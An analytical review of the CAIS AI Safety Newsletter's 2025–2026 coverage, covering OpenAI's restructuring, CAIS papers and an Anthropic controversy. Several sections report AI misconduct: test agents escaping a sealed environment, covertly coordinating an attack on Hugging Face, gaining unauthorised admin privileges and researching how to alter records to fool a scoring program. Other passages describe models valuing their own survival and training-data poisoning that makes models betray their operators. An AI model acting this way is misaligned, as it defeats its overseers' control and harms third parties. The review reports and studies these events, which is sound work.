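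Its reporting on chip exports was more balanced. In May the Commerce Department withdrew the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted exports of chips and models to three tiers of countries. Trump also announced deals to sell the United Arab Emirates up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year and Saudi Arabia a first batch of 18,000. In issue 55, CAIS noted that the deals would bring investment to American companies and help them get around domestic electricity shortages. It also noted that some officials feared losing America's lead in computing power. It concluded that the overall effect was hard to judge because the terms were unclear.

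The newsletter left out the Commerce Department's reasons for withdrawing the rule. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a department official called the Biden policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to share American technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. The chip industry had fought the rule, while Anthropic had asked for stronger controls.

In December the government allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip, which has about six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could previously sell there. CAIS reported the commerce secretary's argument that such sales keep China dependent on American technology, and the Heritage Foundation's reply that China's own chip industry will grow anyway. The newsletter had not presented both sides on preemption, where the Action Fund had campaigned for the kind of state law that preemption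 would block.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's nonprofit, whose board had failed to remove Altman in 2023, still controlled the company at the start of 2025. Under a December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have sold that control to the for-profit side, which would have become a public benefit corporation. Such a company must balance a public purpose against shareholders' returns.

The main story of issue 53, *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, was a letter in which former employees and outside experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. They argued that the attorneys general can enforce the nonprofit's legal duty to humanity, while the new company's directors would partly answer to investors. The public might also lose the cap on investors' profits and OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious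 project that was close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence). "No sale price can compensate for loss of control," the signatories wrote, as quoted by NBC DFW. CAIS summarised their case thoroughly but included no response from OpenAI.

OpenAI changed its plan on 5 May, and CAIS presented more of the company's case in issue 54, *OpenAI Updates Restructure Plan*. Under the new plan, the nonprofit would keep control of the new company and could appoint and remove its directors. Altman argued that issuing ordinary shares would make it easier to raise money. CAIS objected that these shares would have no cap on profits and that choosing directors is a weaker power than overseeing decisions directly.

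The letter's organisers made a similar objection, and OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would keep control "full stop", according to Reuters' *Group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring raises concerns about new revamp plan*. Issue 54 does not include that reply, which does not address the difference between choosing directors and running the company. In its letter to California, described in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, OpenAI confirmed that the nonprofit could dismiss directors but promised it only "access" to the company's technology. CAIS's objection therefore stands, and the board's failure in 2023 strengthens it.

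CAIS mentioned that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI over the first plan, but not that Hendrycks was a safety adviser to xAI, Musk's competing company.

After May the newsletter largely stopped covering OpenAI's restructuring. On 4 August more than 100 experts, former employees and public figures signed a second letter asking OpenAI to be more open about the plan (Encode, 2025). CAIS did not mention the letter in the issue it published eight days later. When OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, CAIS reported it in one line of issue 65, without saying whether the nonprofit had kept control.

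### CAIS's own research

CAIS introduced the two papers in issue 48, *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, as "papers from CAIS". For *Utility Engineering*, researchers gave language models many choices between outcomes and checked whether a single consistent ranking could explain the answers. Such a ranking fit larger models' answers better. Some models valued people in certain countries above others, or their own survival above the wellbeing of some humans. CAIS concluded that models are "optimizing for internally learned values", which goes beyond the evidence it described, because a model can answer hypothetical questions consistently without acting on those answers. EnigmaEval, made with Scale AI and MIT, is a test of 1,184 puzzles from real competitions. The best models solved 7% of the standard puzzles and none of the harder ones.

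The CAIS paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considered what states would do if one of them came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. It argued that a state that controlled such an AI could dominate its rivals, while losing control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project first, for example with cyberattacks, and fear of sabotage would discourage states from racing. The paper called this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It also recommended that governments keep advanced chips and models from terrorists and make more chips at home.

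In issue 49, also titled *Superintelligence Strategy*, CAIS named the paper's three authors and identified Hendrycks as its director. It reported no criticism of the paper and did not mention its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund's director described the paper as "a call to action" in the fund's *New proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation*.

A reader raised a good objection in the comments under the issue, crediting it to the writer Robert Wright. If sabotage is rational, America's rivals should already be sabotaging its AI projects, and they do not seem to be. The paper argued that the threat of sabotage may be enough, which could answer the objection. But American companies were not slowing down in 2025, so any such threat was not working.

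Another critic, in a LessWrong post also called *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that the stakes justify trying for an international moratorium even if it would be hard to enforce. Hendrycks had already written in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, his summary of the paper, that governments seek military dominance and that voluntary pauses by industry "cannot change this reality." This answers only part of the objection, because a treaty between governments would not be a voluntary pause by companies. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja published a longer reply to MAIM's critics in September. CAIS linked to the reply in one sentence and did not describe the criticisms.

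CAIS was less clear about its part in a paper defining AGI. In issue 64 it credited "a large group of people in AI", including Hendrycks, and did not name itself. Seven weeks later, in issue 66, it called the definition its own. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult across ten kinds of mental ability. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 58%, with a score near zero for storing long-term memories. CAIS also called GPT-5 "anticipated", although it had reported the model's release two months earlier.

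Issue 65's headline for the Remote Labor Index, the test of AI agents on freelance projects, included CAIS's name. Even the best agent completed very few of the projects, so CAIS concluded that AI could not automate "most economically valuable work". This was probably true at the time, but freelance projects are only a small part of the economy.

CAIS reported no criticism of the AGI definition or the index either, though it was evidently willing to report an argument about another organisation's project. In the same issue as the index, it covered an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a ban on superintelligence, including Dean Ball's complaint that the letter did not explain how a ban would work and Scott Alexander's defence of such statements.

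### GPT-5

Issue 61, *OpenAI Releases GPT-5*, came out on 12 August 2025, five days after the model. CAIS reported that GPT-5 led on a software engineering test, in LMArena's ranking of chatbots, and on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. It came second to xAI's Grok 4 on abstract patterns and did no better than OpenAI's earlier o3 on several coding tests. CAIS called GPT-5 a "consolidation" of improvements since GPT-4, though many people had expected a great leap.

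CAIS's coverage of GPT-5's safety was thin. It mainly reported that GPT-5 made things up less often, citing OpenAI's figures for difficult health conversations, where the error rate was 1.6%, against 12.9% for o3. The coverage included nothing on biological weapons, cyberattacks or jailbreaks, even though CAIS had explained in issue 60 that OpenAI rated its new ChatGPT agent a "high" biological and chemical risk.

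By December CAIS was running its own tests and publishing the results on an AI Dashboard, so it no longer had to rely on the companies' figures. In issue 66 it ranked Google's Gemini 3 Pro first for ability but ninth for safety, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first for safety. CAIS had developed one of the six safety tests, MASK, with Scale AI to measure whether models lie under pressure. GPT-5.2 also came out in December. CAIS reported the July 2026 release of GPT-5.6 in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* and covered GPT-6 Astra that September.

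These releases bear out CAIS's prediction in the GPT-5 issue that improvements would come continually, "not in big jumps every two years". Its view that ChatGPT lacked the "agency" to be broadly useful in the economy soon became outdated. A year later, the newsletter's headlines were about OpenAI agents that had secretly cooperated before cyberattacks.

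## 2026: AI security incidents, Anthropic and the publisher's own campaign

CAIS published issues 75 to 86 between June and November 2026. In the newsletter's archive, seven of the twelve lead headlines mention OpenAI or Anthropic: three mention only OpenAI, three only Anthropic, and one both. Of the other five, three are about governments and elections and two are about cyberattacks. No headline mentions Google, a competitor of both companies. Only one of the seven company headlines, on the models released in July, is ordinary product news. The other six are about restrictions, security failures, a resignation and an accusation.

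### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an attack by an autonomous AI system. A few days later OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own AI agents, which had got out of a sealed environment during a test of their hacking skills. CAIS covered the incident in three consecutive issues.

*AISN #78*, of 4 August, said that the models had "escaped" and were "loose on the internet" for several days. *AISN #79*, two weeks later, had a headline about "covert cooperation" and a story headed "New Revelations About Rogue AI Agents". The independent investigators used cooler language. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident at OpenAI's offices for METR, which evaluates AI models, and wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had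 coordinated the attack on an "unsanctioned" message board. OpenAI treated the attack as an unintended side effect of testing.

"Escape" is a fair word for software leaving an environment built to contain it, but "covert" is more doubtful because it suggests that the agents were hiding from OpenAI's staff. In issue 79, CAIS wrote only that nobody had noticed the messages and that they seemed to have started when researchers failed to give a model a file it needed. METR did find attempts at concealment, but in those cases agents had researched how to edit or delete the records of their own activity to fool the program that scored the test.

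CAIS's tone was normal for the field, and other writers on AI safety chose similar words. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, said that the agents had "secretly coordinated" and warned about "rogue swarms". In *Ajeya Cotra* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed one of METR's investigators under a heading about "the clearest warning shot we ever get".

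In issues 78 and 79, CAIS said the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. METR concluded on 26 August that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the scoring program worked, "rather than stealing answer keys". CAIS adopted this explanation in issue 80, on 1 September, without telling readers that it had changed its account. Its earlier mistake about the motive had not exaggerated the danger, since agents that study how to deceive their examiners are arguably more worrying than agents that copy answers.

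Issue 80 describes one behavior more dramatically than METR's summary does. METR wrote that some agents took part in experiments that "risked failing their own task" to produce information for the others. CAIS called this one of the most striking revelations and wrote that the agents appeared to "self-sacrifice" and risked ceasing to exist. It also left out METR's finding that the agents were wrong to think the scoring program checked whether they had solved the task in the intended way.

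The same story includes a disagreement about this kind of language. Patel had called the agents a "civilization", and the neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that AIs experience nothing and so cannot truly sacrifice themselves. CAIS gave both views and Patel's reply, then concluded that the behaviour was dangerous whether or not the agents were conscious.

CAIS also used the incident to argue for slower AI development. It wrote in issue 78 that many more models might escape "unless AI development is deliberately slowed down", because computer security improves much more slowly than AI. The argument is plausible, but CAIS presented it as its own view in a news story and quoted nobody who disagreed.

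The next story in that issue compares two open letters. In the first, more than 50 companies argued that America needs open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. CAIS summarised their case, then devoted a paragraph to the objection that malicious users can remove the models' safeguards. In the second, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers asked the US government to help develop ways to slow down automated AI research. CAIS explained why this would be difficult, as the employees had done, but did not argue against trying.

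### New abilities and government policy

CAIS sometimes reports a new AI ability with little mention of risk. In issue 74, from early June, it explained how an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is how to arrange a given number of points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős proposed a limit on the number of pairs, and the model proved him wrong.

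CAIS recalled its February story about AI solving mathematical problems that experts had described as fairly obscure. It then quoted the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Timothy Gowers, who called the new result the first really clear case of AI solving a well-known problem. The comparison showed readers how far the technology had advanced in four months.

In September, *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) opened with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and concerns that it was harder to monitor for misbehaviour. That was a sensible choice after the July break-in.

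The reporting on the White House was mostly careful. In August the administration finished a framework under which companies could give the government up to 30 days to test a model before release, but it decided not to publish the framework. Officials called it voluntary. CAIS warned in bold, with some reason, that the government might enforce it as mandatory, since the government had already used a supply-chain label and export controls to restrict access to AI models. CAIS also reported that Senate Democrats and a conservative think tank had both demanded openness.

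Issue 83, in October, led with "Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord", about voluntary commitments the companies had signed with President Trump on 29 September. The headline is neutral, whereas CAIS had responded to the 2024 Seoul promises with "Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient".

### The paper on AI betrayal

The May 2026 paper on AI betrayal, which CAIS summarised at length in issue 74, covers adversaries who secretly change an AI system's goals and adversaries who openly take control of it. (CAIS counted accidental misalignment as another cause of betrayal, but the paper does not concentrate on it.)

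CAIS gave examples of who might do this. A country could make an enemy's autonomous weapons fire on their own side, and an engineer who had lost a job to AI could take revenge on the company responsible. A developer could secretly instruct its models to betray the government during operations the developer objected to. The last example resembles a fear that Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War might raise, although CAIS did not name Anthropic in the story.

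One method is to put text, images or code with hidden patterns online. Developers train their models on much of the internet, so they may collect the poisoned material too, and they cannot reliably filter all of it out. A more skilled attacker could break into a developer's computers and alter the model directly.

The paper's main argument is that this danger could be useful. Leaders who think their AI systems might betray them may hesitate to use AI in weapons or let it do research, especially because a disloyal model could make the next one disloyal too. CAIS called this "deterrence by betrayal" and presented it as an addition to *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which the threat of sabotage discourages states from racing.

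CAIS reported no objections, though the deterrent works only if leaders believe in it, and companies under pressure from competitors may accept the risk. The events of the summer partly support both the deterrent and this objection. CAIS later reported in issue 79 that OpenAI discovered in early July that its agents had gained administrative privileges on internal systems. OpenAI fixed the system and continued training, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI slowed its research and delayed Astra only after that attack. A second objection is that poisoning AI systems to encourage caution also makes the systems already in use more dangerous.

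### Anthropic from March to November

In March, issue 69 covered two stories about Anthropic. One was the company's dispute with the Department of War over military uses of its models, in which the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge ruled the label illegal, and CAIS reported the ruling in one sentence of issue 80.

The other story reported that in February Anthropic had dropped a core commitment from its safety framework, the promise to pause unilaterally if it could not keep its models safe. CAIS had left this promise out of its 2023 story about the framework, so its readers learned of the strongest part of the policy mainly through its removal.

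Critics objected to the change for different reasons. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought Anthropic had always paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to present harms, such as ordinary errors by chatbots. CAIS, whose main concern is catastrophes, has almost the opposite complaint.

In June CAIS sided with the government against Anthropic. The company released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June, and three days later the government ordered it to block access for all foreign nationals, including those among its own employees. Anthropic complied by suspending the model for everyone. According to *AISN #75*, the government reportedly acted because Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that bypassed Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks.

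Anthropic replied that probably no developer could make a model completely immune to jailbreaks, and that Fable's safeguards were better than those of any earlier model. CAIS quoted this reply and countered that Anthropic itself had decided the same model was too dangerous to release without safeguards, so if people could "easily" get around them, Fable was dangerous too. The argument is valid, but CAIS gave no evidence that the jailbreak was easy. CAIS also worries about companies completely automating AI research, and added that a government willing to block a model might forbid that too.

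The same issue described an essay in which Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow down or pause frontier AI. CAIS noted that Anthropic would not pause alone, and criticised AI companies in general for racing to automate research even though they recognised the danger. Stan (2026) made the same criticism in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, and pointed out that both companies had called for a slowdown, released flagship models and filed to go public within the same two weeks.

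On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over the danger of human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote that the announcement had caused a surge of public attention, which grew when the heads of AI companies also called for a slowdown. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Coxon criticised Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic.

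Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Some critics thought Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerated the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would suit them. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) disagreed in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, because dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened in private conversations over several months.

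These arguments divided AI safety advocates. Issue 85, on 10 November, reported that some wanted to back the developers they thought most responsible, while others wanted to press all developers to stop. CAIS was itself involved in the dispute, and eight days later it publicly attacked the developer with the strongest reputation for safety.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on its own website on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories make four charges in three sentences:

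- Anthropic warns that AI which improves itself could escape human control, yet "races to build it first".
- It uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public.
- It has "quietly weakened its safety pledges".
- It has lobbied for "self-serving regulation".

They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". In an introduction to the statement, the organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but argue that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company.

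The signatories are unusually varied. They include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and the founders of PauseAI, who all want to stop frontier AI development, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who wants to speed it up. Gary Marcus and Émile Torres, who often criticise the AI industry, also signed, as did the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Sheldon Glashow, three winners of the Fields Medal, and Lawrence Lessig, who had supported SB 1047. The website does not list Bengio, Hinton or Russell, the three AI researchers CAIS had featured in 2024 as supporters of SB 1047.

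The range of signatories shows that many different people distrust Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about how safe the company is, since mathematicians, novelists and philosophers have no special knowledge of its work. Some signatories also have commercial interests in AI. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

CAIS described its own role inconsistently. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it said it had "joined a rare coalition" in signing the statement. But Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that CAIS had organised the statement, and both contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS. Hendrycks is the last signatory listed.

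The newsletter was more honest about this than the press release. In *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that CAIS had "led" the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories. They said so in the story's second paragraph, slightly higher up than the August 2024 disclosure about SB 1047, but again wrote only "CAIS". The greeting calls the publisher the Center for AI Safety, so a new reader might not have realized that CAIS was the publisher.

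Their wording still took CAIS's side. The headline, "Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public", does not reveal that the newsletter's publisher was the accuser. In the story, the writers said that the statement "highlighted" Anthropic's risk-taking and "points out" what the company had done. Both verbs imply that the charges are true, so "alleged" would have been fairer.

The charges vary in strength. The first is largely true, and Anthropic does not really deny it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in October to similar criticism from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, who had listed nine ways in which Anthropic seemed to act against its own warnings. Mowshowitz (2026) published the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to start a "race to the top", in which one company raises the standard for the others by showing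 that it can build AI responsibly. The disagreement is over whether this works. If it does not, Anthropic's success mostly adds another fast competitor to the race.

The charge about weakened pledges is also true, except for the word "quietly", since CAIS had reported the change to its own readers in March. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. But when Anthropic answered Coxon in September, it still cited its safety framework as evidence of its caution, which supports the complaint about branding.

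The charge of "self-serving regulation" is the weakest. CAIS accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, and a leaked bill Anthropic had drafted would have overridden many state laws. Mowshowitz thought the draft was "not clearly superior to passing nothing". But Anthropic had supported SB 53, and Amodei said it had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. In October it also told Newsom that California should be able to ask a court to block dangerous models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). A company that cared only about profit would be unlikely to ask for that, since a court could then block that company's models.

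Amodei gave other examples of costly decisions, including adopting strong safeguards against biological weapons, delaying the release of the Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. He also admitted mistakes. One concerned a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed its models' hacking incidents on a misconfigured test.

Whether Anthropic is "safe" depends partly on what it is compared with. In December 2025, CAIS's own AI Dashboard had ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first for safety. The ranking does not contradict the statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company", because a developer can take large risks with its next model even if the current one does well on tests. But it does make the statement harder for a newcomer to interpret, since rivals' models scored worse on CAIS's measurements.

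Opinion elsewhere in AI safety ranged from mixed to hostile. Mowshowitz wrote that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

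### Hendrycks's advisory roles

Hendrycks's links to other AI companies matter more when CAIS campaigns against one of their competitors. He became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023, the year it launched, and an adviser to Scale AI in November 2024. He took a salary of one dollar from each.

In June 2026 SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, sold shares to the public at a valuation of more than $2.5 trillion. CAIS covered the sale in one item in issue 75, but did not criticize xAI's safety record or mention Hendrycks's connection to the company. In issue 78 CAIS reported that SpaceX's AI business was suing to overturn California's AI transparency rules, again without mentioning Hendrycks's connection.

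The second item was unflattering to the company, and nothing suggests that xAI was involved in the MisAnthropic Statement. CAIS could also argue that Anthropic deserved more scrutiny because it made stronger claims about safety. But xAI competes directly with Anthropic, and CAIS had made a former xAI employee its president in the same month as the SpaceX share sale. It had not organised a similar statement before that sale. Readers who knew about these links could have judged the different treatment for themselves.
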